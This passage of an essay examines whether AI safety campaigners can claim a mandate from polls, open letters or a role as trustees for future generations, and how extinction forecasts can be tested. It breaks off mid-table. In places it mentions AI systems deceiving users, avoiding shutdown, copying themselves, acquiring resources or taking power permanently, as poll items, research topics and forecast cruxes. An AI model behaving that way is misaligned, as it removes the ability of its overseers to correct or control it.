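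People might answer differently if they had to give something up. In the declaration's poll, the statement in favour of more independent AI included a warning that strict controls would "slow progress and block useful systems", but it didn't specify which systems or how long the delay would be. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, so many respondents must have wanted both the cures and the pause. A pollster could have asked them how many years they would wait for a cure in exchange for a given reduction in risk, which is much closer to the decision a regulator has to make.

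Costs can strongly affect support when people can picture them. RealClearPolling reports that only 12 per cent of respondents in one poll would support a data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50. This cost comes from building AI, so it made people more cautious about AI. A ban that made medicines or software more expensive might make people less cautious, but the polls on superintelligence did not test this.

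Campaigners might reply that better-informed people are more worried, but the link between knowledge and worry may be weaker than it looks. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79 per cent thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. But the quiz included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and it counted "already can" as the right answer. People who were already worried about AI were probably more likely to give that answer.

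Detailed questions don't always favour campaigners. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked Americans in two ways whether they preferred to slow AI down or speed it up. In both versions, 72 per cent preferred slowing it down, but the share who preferred speeding it up was 8 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the more detailed one. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favour faster development.

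### How much people care

Even people who sincerely agree with a campaign may not want their government to spend much time on it. Pollsters call an issue's importance to voters its salience. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. Only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two.

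YouGov also found less concern about extinction than about other possible effects of AI. In its poll, 18 per cent of respondents were "very concerned" about AI ending the human race. At least 37 per cent were very concerned about each of the fifteen other effects it asked about, including the replacement of human jobs (45 per cent) and fake video and audio (63 per cent). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, concluded from the university's own poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

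People can mean what they say about extinction without naming it as a top issue. Few voters would name aircraft maintenance as a top issue, but most would be angry if the government stopped inspecting planes. Jain also points out that opinion can change quickly once people feel the consequences of a decision, citing abortion in the United States. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

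The low salience of AI risk weakens advocates' claim to represent the public's priorities. An advocate can cite good evidence that most people want stricter AI rules, but the evidence is against her if she says they want ministers to deal with extinction risk before jobs, fraud or child safety.

### Opinion outside the United States

Every poll discussed so far covers Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. There is some evidence that they are unusually worried. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Some 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

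*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. This is only a rough guide to opinions on superintelligence, since someone who enjoys using a translation app may still fear a machine that nobody can control. But a group that wants to speak for humanity cannot assume that people in Nigeria or South Korea share the views of likely voters in the United States.

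These surveys also leave out children, though many of them, unlike unborn people, are old enough to be asked. More than two billion people are under 18, and they will live with the consequences of today's decisions for longer than most of the adults surveyed.

### Open letters as attempts at a mandate

Campaigners have also tried to show public support by collecting signatures. The organiser of an open letter counts only the people who say yes, while a pollster tries to find a sample that resembles the population and counts every answer, including "no" and "not sure".

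The 2023 letter calling for a pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn. That is many more people than a poll of 1,000 includes, but the count can't be used to estimate what share of the public supports a pause. Nobody knows how many people saw the letter and decided not to sign, or what everyone else would have done if they had seen it. The signers amount to about four in every million people alive, but the rest didn't necessarily disagree, since most had probably never heard of the letter. The count shows that at least that many people were willing to sign, and it depends heavily on how much publicity the letter received.

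People who cite a long list of signatures can also make it sound more authoritative than it is. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* says that "over 33,700 experts" signed the letter, although anyone could sign it. Signing also didn't commit anyone to act on the letter. Elon Musk signed it and then founded his own AI company, xAI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The initial signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. The researchers' signatures carry some weight as expert opinion. Fry's signature may bring the statement to more people's attention, but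 he has no more authority to speak for those people than any other signatory.

The organisers gave ordinary people a part in the decision by making public support a condition for lifting the ban. At the same time, they released the Bryson Gillette survey, which gave some idea of what Americans who had not signed thought. The 2023 letter could show only that its signers wanted a pause.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 drew on a wider range of organisations. Hardin writes that its supporters drafted it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to "ratify" it. That word usually means approval by a body that can bind others, such as a parliament ratifying a treaty, but those who met in New Orleans could commit only themselves and, at most, their organisations.

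The declaration still drew an unusually wide range of supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Individual supporters included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People who disagree about so much are unlikely to have signed out of loyalty to one party, so their agreement is some evidence that the declaration appeals to both left and right, though not necessarily equally. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

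Supporters may also have signed for different reasons. The declaration's 33 principles cover subjects from children's development to criminal penalties for executives. An actor may care most about companies replacing her with a digital copy, and a pastor about chatbots that pretend to be friends. Either could support the document as a whole while having doubts about banning superintelligence.

Ekō's petition page for the public, Stop the Race to Replace, displays principles from the declaration, including the ban on superintelligence. But beside the form, Ekō asks people to sign if they agree that "artificial intelligence should adapt to humanity". It calls there for dignity, accountability and technology that improves people's lives, and doesn't mention a ban. An advocate could fairly say that the signers want AI to serve people, but would need more evidence to say that they all want to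 prohibit superintelligence.

### What an organisation's signature says about its members

Union members pay dues and usually elect leaders they can replace. When these leaders sign a declaration, they have more authority to speak for their members than a think tank's staff have to speak for the public. That authority is strongest on the issues members joined the union to address. A teachers' union can speak with some confidence about AI in classrooms, but its members did not choose their leaders for their views on human extinction, and many may not know that the union has signed anything on the subject.

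An organisation's signature is stronger or weaker evidence of its members' views depending on how the organisation decided to sign. A vote of all members after a debate would be good evidence, and a resolution by elected delegates would be weaker but still useful. If the president signed after a phone call, the signature is mainly evidence of what the president thinks. An official who receives the declaration can ask each organisation how it decided.

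It also matters who signed. The page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logo of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, but not that of the AFL-CIO, the union federation whose name the institute shares. Hardin's press release lists Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals as an individual endorser, so his endorsement doesn't show that every evangelical in the association is a supporter.

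Adding up the memberships would produce an even less reliable number. Common Cause and Common Cause California both appear on the page, and a teacher in Los Angeles could belong to both and to her union. She would then be counted three times, even if she opposed the declaration.

### What public support can authorise

Polls can justify a policy position for the people they cover at the time they are taken. An advocate who tells the United States Congress that most American adults want more regulation of AI is reporting public opinion accurately, and lawmakers have good reason to listen. The claim has to be checked against new polls as opinion changes, and campaigners are trying to change it. The Future of Life Institute announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five American states in 2026. Trying to persuade voters is legitimate, but if the campaign works, later polls in those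 states will partly reflect its influence.

Agreeing with an organisation on one issue is different from choosing it as a representative. The 69 per cent who supported a ban on superintelligence did not appoint the Future of Life Institute to negotiate one, and they have no say in which compromises it accepts. They may not want it to speak for them on other issues, and they cannot vote out its leaders if it changes its position.

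Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and the most popular choices were international scientific organisations and national regulators. It also asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. Many chose university researchers, international bodies or non-profit researchers, while one in five trusted nobody. This gives non-profit researchers some claim to be heard as advisers. But people can trust an adviser without authorising that adviser to act for them. A patient who trusts her doctor, for example, still expects to decide whether to have an operation.

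Advocates who rely on polls for a mandate take on some of a delegate's obligations. If most people came to want superintelligence sooner, these advocates would have to admit that they had lost their mandate. They could still argue that the majority was wrong, but they would then be acting as trustees. Those who defend future generations may often have to act as trustees, because living voters could prefer benefits for themselves to safety for people born later.

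No poll or petition can show that future generations have given their permission. A pollster could ask living people how much they would sacrifice to protect their descendants, and the answers would help a government decide how much to spend. But those descendants might have asked for more, or for something else.

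## The case for trustees and the objections to it

Because unborn people cannot give anyone permission, advocates who want to speak for them usually argue that they need a trustee, much as a young child does. Philosophers and political theorists have developed this argument since at least the 1980s, mostly in discussing the environment. In outline, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions made now affect people who are not yet born.
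2. People whom a decision affects deserve consideration when others make it.
3. Unborn people cannot speak for themselves.
4. Present voters and officials have reasons to neglect them.
5. Therefore, someone should speak for them.

Several writers have contributed to the case for trustees. According to Zwarthoed's *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018), Kavka and Warren (1983) and Andrew Dobson (1996) held that future people deserve a voice because our decisions will affect them. Kristian Skagen Ekeli added in 2005 that representatives of future people could bring arguments and information into public debate that others would leave out. Thompson's *Representing Future Generations* (2010) explained why democracies tend to neglect future people. More recently, MacAskill has called on people alive today to act as trustees for later generations.

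### Why unborn people deserve consideration

Thompson points out that many policies have their greatest effects a century or more after governments adopt them, and that later citizens may be unable to reverse the damage. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say that such a policy harms any particular future person, so he thinks a trustee should avoid referring to particular people.

The claim that future people deserve consideration often rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is attractive partly because it helps explain why governments were wrong to exclude certain groups in the past. Zwarthoed mentions women, Black people and Jews, who were greatly affected by other people's decisions. Supporters of the principle think not having been born yet is also a poor reason to exclude someone.

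Taken literally, the principle would give unborn people nearly all the power. On the longtermists' lower estimate of 10^14 future people, those now alive would hold fewer than one vote in 10,000. Zwarthoed says that supporters need a further argument for giving future people a say but limiting its weight, and mentions a veto as an alternative to votes. The trustee argument requires only that somebody consider unborn people's interests, as a family court considers a baby's interests in a custody dispute without giving the baby a vote.

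The political theorist Ludvig Beckman doubts that democracy requires us to include unborn people. In *Enfranchising the future*, a survey of ways to represent later generations, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain that his objection depends on what "affected" means. A law affects people in the legal sense when it sets their duties and entitlements. Our laws will do that for people in 2200 only if those people keep them, since each generation can change the laws it inherits. For example, a parliament in 2150 could repeal an AI licensing law passed today. If only the people a law binds have a right to help make it, unborn people have no such right.

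But no parliament can reverse an extinction or remove poison from groundwater by passing a law. Most theorists therefore count people as affected if a decision changes their lives, whether or not it binds them legally. Beckman still has a good point, because a duty not to harm people doesn't depend on their belonging to the electorate. A factory owner must not poison the next town, even though its residents have no vote on how she runs the factory. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä 2024) similarly treats the all-affected principle as a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about people governing themselves.

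Fritsch argues in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations* that if democracy means taking turns at ruling and being ruled, the present generation owes later ones a fair turn. This democratic argument doesn't depend on who is affected.

Officials should care whether the argument appeals to justice or to democracy. If it appeals to justice, according to Zwarthoed, representing future generations is only a means to treating them more fairly, and a government should abandon it if it doesn't work or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If it appeals to democracy, a decision made without that representation is defective even if the outcome is good. An AI safety group that appeals to justice therefore has to show that listening to it is likely to make policy fairer to future generations.

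### Why present people might neglect them

Thompson gives four reasons why democracies favour the present. People tend to prefer benefits that come soon, and politicians who respond to voters turn that preference into law. Democracy also relies on the old idea that the people who live under a law are the best judges of it, which favours people who are already alive. Politicians hold office for a limited time and want results before they leave. Finally, older citizens are numerous, and governments often favour them at the expense of children.

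He also considers some reasons for not worrying. Voters care about their children and grandchildren, but he replies that these ties weaken the further ahead we look. Later generations may be richer and know more, but that may not compensate them for irreversible harm. He does see an advantage in democracy's attachment to the present, because it makes it harder for zealots to persuade a democracy to sacrifice living people for a glorious future. According to the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), democracies also provide better for future generations than autocracies do in areas such as forests, public finances and early education.

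The charge of neglecting future generations fits some AI dangers better than others. Thompson distinguishes this neglect from short-sightedness, in which people fail to look after their own future. A government that ignores an AI disaster likely to kill today's voters is short-sighted, and an advocate can object without mentioning future generations.

Trustees matter more when the interests of living and later people diverge. Suppose a country with many elderly citizens could find a treatment for dementia sooner by accepting a small chance that a few companies gain permanent control of its government. The elderly would get most of the benefit. People born in 2100 would bear much of the risk, and nobody in the debate would have a personal reason to speak for them.

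### Guardians of children and proxies for patients

Supporters of trustees often compare unborn people with infants. In 2005 teaching notes for Lancaster University, O'Neill writes that the adults who care for infants represent them imperfectly but not illegitimately. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) prefer a medical comparison. When a patient can't consent to treatment, a close relative may decide instead, but she has to base her decision on what the patient would have agreed to.

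Both comparisons support the idea that someone may speak for a person who can't, but they give much less support to someone who has appointed herself. A family tie usually determines who speaks for a child or a patient, and a court can decide if there are no relatives or they disagree. Suppose a stranger walks into a hospital and tells the surgeon to operate on an unconscious man. If she saw his accident, the surgeon should listen carefully to her account of it, but he wouldn't let her sign the consent form, however much she cared about the man.

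Other people can also check what a guardian or proxy does. A patient's friends may remember what he said when he was well, and he may recover and complain. A teacher may notice that a guardian is neglecting a child, and the child may object after growing up. An advocate for people in 2200 has no earlier wishes to consult and will be dead before any of them can object. If she wants strict AI rules, she also asks more of other people than a patient's sister does in deciding about his operation, because everyone else would have to live under those rules.

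People have also used this kind of representation to keep others out of politics. According to the Lancaster University notes, it was once used to justify husbands representing their wives and masters their servants. Burke described "virtual representation" as "a communion of interests, and sympathy in feelings and desires" between people and trustees they had not chosen, and the Whigs used the idea to oppose extending the vote. O'Neill answers that those cases involved power over people and a failure to recognise their dignity, and that speaking for someone who cannot speak involves neither. He adds that people who can speak for themselves should do so.

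This answer protects advocates for unborn people, but not an organisation that claims to be a trustee for humanity as a whole. Most living people can say what they think about AI. An organisation that appoints itself their trustee because it understands the technology better than they do is more like the husband than the parent of an infant.

Even Burke thought that virtual representation required someone in politics who shared the absent people's interests. He denied that Irish Catholics had anyone like that, and the Lancaster University notes put unborn people in the same position. The political theorist Robert Goodin hoped that public debate would help. People who must justify their proposals in public have to give reasons others can accept, and so may come to treat other people's interests as their own. This is most likely to work when those others can answer back, as pensioners can when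 a minister ignores them. People living in 2200 cannot correct a minister today who misjudges their interests.

### Knowledge and care

In *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, O'Neill concludes that a claim to speak for others without authorisation, accountability or presence relies on "epistemic claims, coupled with care", that is, on knowing about the absent people and caring what happens to them. His notes give the example of ecologists who claim to speak for nature because of what they know about it.

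Many AI safety groups similarly offer expertise and concern for future people. A researcher who has tested whether AI models deceive their users knows something relevant to those people's lives, and she may care deeply about them. Her knowledge is easier to check than her care because other researchers can repeat her tests.

Two researchers with the same knowledge and care can still disagree about whether to pause AI development. O'Neill's answer gives both of them a reason to speak, but officials can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

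O'Neill also warns in the notes that people who speak for nature can have too much influence. At Nagarhole National Park in India, the forest department moved to remove 6,000 tribal people because they competed with tigers for game. Knowledge of tigers doesn't settle whether the tigers should come before the people. In Spain, a man who lived beside a nature park in the Sierra Nevada pointed to a wall he had built from local stone and said that this was nature, whereas the park was artificial. He and the park's managers disagreed about what to protect, and an ecologist could not have settled that by measurement. Similarly, an engineer's knowledge of AI risk doesn't settle what should be protected or whose interests should come first.

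### Whom would future people accept?

Following Saward, Byskov and Hyams think that a claim to represent people ordinarily succeeds only if those people accept it. Future people can't do that, so either nobody can legitimately represent them or we need a weaker test. Byskov and Hyams propose hypothetical acceptance, which means that a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way we can reasonably expect those people would approve of if they could.

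The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already criticised arguments of this kind. He argued that if you would have agreed to an arrangement because it is fair and sensible, its fairness is the reason to accept it, and your imaginary agreement adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams do not say whether he was right, but they suggest that people who agree with him can read their test as a demand for fair consideration of future people's interests. If Dworkin was right, an advocate who says that future generations would accept her is claiming only that she treats their interests fairly.

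Byskov and Hyams also recognise that it would be "all too easy" for anyone to claim such approval, so they derive two more practical tests for climate policy. One requires a representative to have lived, to a reasonable degree, with the harm climate change does or with hazards it is likely to make worse. An adviser can explain the science of drought to a representative, but will find it much harder to convey what it is like to live through one.

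The other test is whether a representative is motivated enough to represent future people fairly against the interests of people alive today. An ambitious person could pretend to care in order to gain status or power, so Byskov and Hyams prefer not to rely on what candidates say about themselves. They cite psychological studies in which having similar experiences often led to empathy, and empathy often led to a desire to help. Both tests therefore favour members of communities that climate change is already harming.

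Byskov and Hyams answer three objections. One is that representatives whom future people would accept might treat living people unfairly. They reply that choosing a representative is different from choosing a policy. Living people would have representatives too, the two sides would have to compromise, and each side's power would depend on how the institution was designed.

Another objection is that communities in trouble may want help now, such as flood defences that their grandchildren will have to pay for. Byskov and Hyams answer that many policies help both present and future generations. Reducing inequality, for example, makes people less vulnerable today and may also do so later. They also expect people who have suffered from climate change to feel empathy for others and want to spare them.

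The last objection is that some countries have suffered much less than others and might have to bring in representatives from abroad. Byskov and Hyams would choose representatives nationally and internationally. They cite recent floods in Germany and wildfires in the United States as evidence that most countries have people with relevant experience.

Their reply about immediate help is the least convincing. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey mention a similar doubt about young people, who may prefer quick help adapting to a warmer climate over emission cuts whose benefits lie far in the future. A woman whose house floods every winter can sympathize with people in 2150 and still want a flood wall before emission cuts.

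### Applying the tests to AI safety groups

Climate change already has victims who resemble its later victims, but nobody has lived through human extinction. If it happens, there will be no later people whose experience a representative could share. The nearest experience may be that of people who survived a genocide or an epidemic that killed most of their community. They know what it is like to lose nearly everyone and to be among the last speakers of a language.

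Other AI dangers suggest other representatives. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship built on AI surveillance could look to dissidents who have lived under constant watch. Someone who fears that people will gradually lose control to machines could ask people who were wrongly refused a benefit by a computer system and could find no official able to overrule it. For mass unemployment, workers already replaced by software would be obvious candidates.

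Working for an AI safety group doesn't give anyone these experiences. It may give people expert knowledge of AI models, but Byskov and Hyams think representatives can get scientific knowledge from advisers. Their experience test therefore suggests that AI safety groups should advise the representatives of future people rather than serve as representatives themselves.

A group could reasonably reply that the experience test doesn't suit a danger without precedent. If only people who had been through a disaster could speak for its future victims, nobody could speak before the first one, and after an extinction it would be too late. But Byskov and Hyams also relied on shared experience as evidence of motivation, so a group that rejects the test has to show in some other way that it cares about future generations.

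Campaigners who expect AI to kill everyone have an obvious reason to try to stop it, since they would die too. This makes it easier to believe they want to prevent extinction, but it is weak evidence that they care about later people. A person who wants only to save herself and her children has no reason to care whether people in 2200 are free. Officials could look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether a group has published findings that weakened its own case, or supported measures that would help later people but disappoint its donors. Even a good record would leave some doubt, as it does with any representative.

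Hypothetical acceptance also becomes odd when the danger is extinction. Only people who exist can approve of anything, so we have to imagine people in a future where humanity survived. They would probably be grateful to whoever saved it, but they might disagree about whether that was the campaigners who slowed AI down or the engineers who made it safe.

### Claims that nobody can reject

Saward thinks every representative claim must leave room for people to reject it, but Byskov and Hyams note that he accepts hypothetical consent. His theory therefore doesn't rule out speaking for unborn people. Still, if an advocate tells a committee that future generations want a ban on superintelligence, only living people can contradict her.

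Setälä helps explain why this is a problem even if the trustee argument is sound. She distinguishes negligence, in which policymakers don't properly consider future people's interests, from misrepresentation, in which someone gets those interests wrong through ignorance or bias, or on purpose. An advocate can reduce negligence just by raising the subject, but each new advocate may also misrepresent future people. Setälä observes that speakers may invoke future generations for goals as different as a healthy environment and the restoration of an empire. She recommends inclusive debate among living people to correct misrepresentation, but thinks it may do less to reduce negligence.

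The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that people who speak for future generations may find it a convenient way to advance their own agenda. As the Blog of the APA summarises her concern, future people "can't contradict them". Even an honest advocate can do this. Someone who has distrusted large companies all her life will find it natural to assume that people in 2200 would want them broken up.

Theorists have replied that people can represent others without being elected, and Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss three ways. According to Andrew Rehfeld, someone is a representative if the relevant audience, such as a court, recognises her as one. He thinks the audience may use any rule to decide. For instance, other countries may recognise whoever controls a nation's army. Karnein and others object that the rule has to meet some standard. If a ministry recognised whichever AI group had the best publicity,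 that group would count as a representative under Rehfeld's definition, but the ministry would have no good reason to think that the group served unborn people.

Jane Mansbridge's idea of surrogate representation covers politicians who speak for people outside their districts because of a shared identity or cause. Her example is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as representing gay and lesbian people nationwide. Frank's own voters knew about this work and could have removed him if they disliked it, as Montanaro (2008) points out in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, but AI safety groups have no voters who could remove them.

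Philip Pettit describes "indicative" representatives, such as juries, who can be expected to act as the people they represent would act in their place. To do so, they need independence, a clear and limited brief, and outside scrutiny. An independent public body might meet these conditions, but a campaign group usually writes its own brief.

In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argued that we should judge advocacy groups such as Oxfam by how they use their power, not as representatives. Her approach would avoid much of this dispute. An official who took it could ask whether an AI safety group exaggerates its evidence, hides who funds it, or uses its access to ministers to keep other groups out. Living people can detect and report such misuse, so it doesn't matter here that unborn people can't complain.

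Montanaro, by contrast, thinks some unelected speakers can be democratic representatives, and wants to judge them by whether they respond to the people they speak for and include people whom elections leave out. This test works better for the singer Bono, who claimed to represent Africans, than for an advocate of unborn people, because Africans can say what they think of him.

Rubenstein's approach is therefore more useful for judging how AI safety groups behave, but it doesn't establish that they represent anyone. If a group wins a seat on an advisory body by telling ministers that it represents future generations, officials still need to know whether it does. Winning influence with a claim the group can't support could count as a misuse of power under Rubenstein's own approach.

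### Needing a trustee and being one

Even if none of these objections succeeds, the argument shows only that someone should speak for unborn people, not that any particular volunteer should. Similarly, a town's need for a judge doesn't oblige its residents to obey the first person who claims the job.

Theorists who want representatives for the future have usually proposed some way of choosing them:

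| Source | Who would speak for future people | How they would be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Dobson | Members of environmental organisations, with seats in parliament | Members of these organisations would elect them |
| Ekeli | Members of specialised parties, with power to delay laws | All voters would elect them, using a second vote |
| Byskov and Hyams | People whom climate change has already harmed | A selection process would favour those with that experience |
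| Thompson | Experts on a commission, or ordinary citizens in an assembly | For a commission, an appointment process would keep out people biased towards the present |

Dobson's proposal comes closest to giving campaigners a formal role. Thompson objects that it would give members of environmental groups two votes and everyone else one, and that these groups disagree. AI safety groups also disagree, for example about whether to ban superintelligence or regulate its development. Ekeli's plan treats voters equally, but the government would have to decide which parties were really devoted to the future.

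Thompson doubts that parliaments can include representatives who have no real constituents. Since future people can't hold anyone to account, he would define the duties of a special role and hold its occupant to them. One of his models is the tribune of ancient Rome, who had a specific duty to protect the common people, was independent of other authorities and could block laws. A campaign group can give itself a similar duty but can also change it whenever it likes.

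He would also limit trustees to protecting later people's ability to govern themselves, rather than promoting all their interests. In the less demanding version of his principle, each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. In the more demanding version, it should increase the next generation's capacity as far as it can without reducing its own.

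This, like an appeal to keeping options open, gives a trustee good reason to oppose an AI system that could take power permanently, but little help in choosing between ordinary rules. Karnein has doubts even about appeals to later people's autonomy, because respecting autonomy usually means respecting what people actually prefer. Still, it is fairly safe to guess that people in 2200 will want some control over their government.

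Until governments create trustees for future generations, volunteers have a reasonable case for speaking up for unborn people. Thompson thinks such trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much. A passer-by who finds an injured man in the road may help him without being appointed, because he needs help and nobody better placed is there, but this doesn't entitle her to send the ambulance away. Similarly, an AI safety group that speaks for unborn people because nobody else does should welcome a properly chosen trustee, even one who disagrees with it.

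## Can claims about survival and the future be tested?

An official who accepts that unborn people need someone to speak for them still has to decide whether to believe those who offer to do it. Critics of AI safety groups often say she has no way to decide, because the groups' claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. Critics use the word for three separate complaints. The first is that nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to use the answer. The second is that the people whom advocates claim to represent can never contradict them. The third is that the argument fits any evidence, so that well-behaved and badly behaved AI both seem to support it.

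An advocate's claims can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a geologist who warns that a volcano will probably erupt within a thousand years doesn't expect to live to see whether she was right. But the villagers below can tell her that they would rather stay, and she can say in advance which measurements would make her withdraw the warning.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

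In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in detail against relying on such forecasts. They object to governments acting on guesses about the probability of extinction, but not to people making them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation and should not rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

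Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. First, she could count similar past events, as car insurers do when they use other drivers' accidents to price a policy. But nobody has ever built a superintelligent machine and lost control of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to help. Second, she could reason from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory covers the danger from AI, which depends on future inventions and on what governments do. Without either, she can only ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

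A good forecasting record is very little evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so greatly exaggerates the smallest risks. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score higher. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent when it is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, and nobody could detect the mistake from her other predictions.

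Estimates differ as widely as one would expect from this argument. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having forecast it correctly, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

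Even the lower median is high enough to worry a government. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 3 per cent risk means 246 million expected deaths and a 0.38 per cent risk means 31 million, without counting 10^16 future people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore question both estimates rather than arguing that policymakers should simply prefer the superforecasters'. They think both could be far too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

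People at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI safety, have had similar doubts about the available methods. They noted that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably anticipate breakthroughs in AI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a study of the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations.

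Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. She disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, and she has also co-written research for the Forecasting Research Institute. One benefit mentioned in a summary of the paper is accountability, since anyone can track which forecasters are right about AI progress. A campaigner who speaks only of a "serious risk" never has to admit a mistake. This is a good reason to ask campaigners for numerical forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't show that someone who is good at predicting test scores is good at predicting extinction.

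An unreliable probability is also a poor reason to assume that the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether the policies should not also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A law requiring companies to report serious accidents might pass both tests. A permanent ban on advanced AI would fail the first, because it would sacrifice a great deal if there were no danger, and doing nothing would fail the second.

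### What the first results showed

Some of the tournament's 172 questions concerned the near future, and by 2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

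Campaigners can fairly point out that the less worried group was more surprised. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Institute also found no consistent relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term dangers.

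An official therefore can't use these results to decide whom to believe about 2100, but they should still change some people's minds. Someone who dismissed the danger because she thought powerful AI was a century away now has less reason to dismiss it. The results don't weaken the objection that killing everybody would be extremely hard, since an AI system that can solve olympiad problems may be no better at doing that.

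The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. In an earlier round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research, because some experts believe that AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

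The panel has also considered disasters that would leave people alive to check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its members' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI directly. If such a catastrophe happened, survivors could see who had expected it. If it didn't, people would learn much less, because even a forecaster who gave it a 5 per cent chance would have expected it not to happen.

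### Events that would change people's minds

Forecasters who disagree about 2100 can still agree on what they would learn from an event in 2028. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued online and joined video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

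Both groups could describe the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also asked them to look for "cruxes", events whose outcome would change someone's estimate. Most of these outcomes would be known by 2030. Several cruxes concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's median risk if it happens | If it does not | Sceptics' median risk if it happens | If it does not |
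|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
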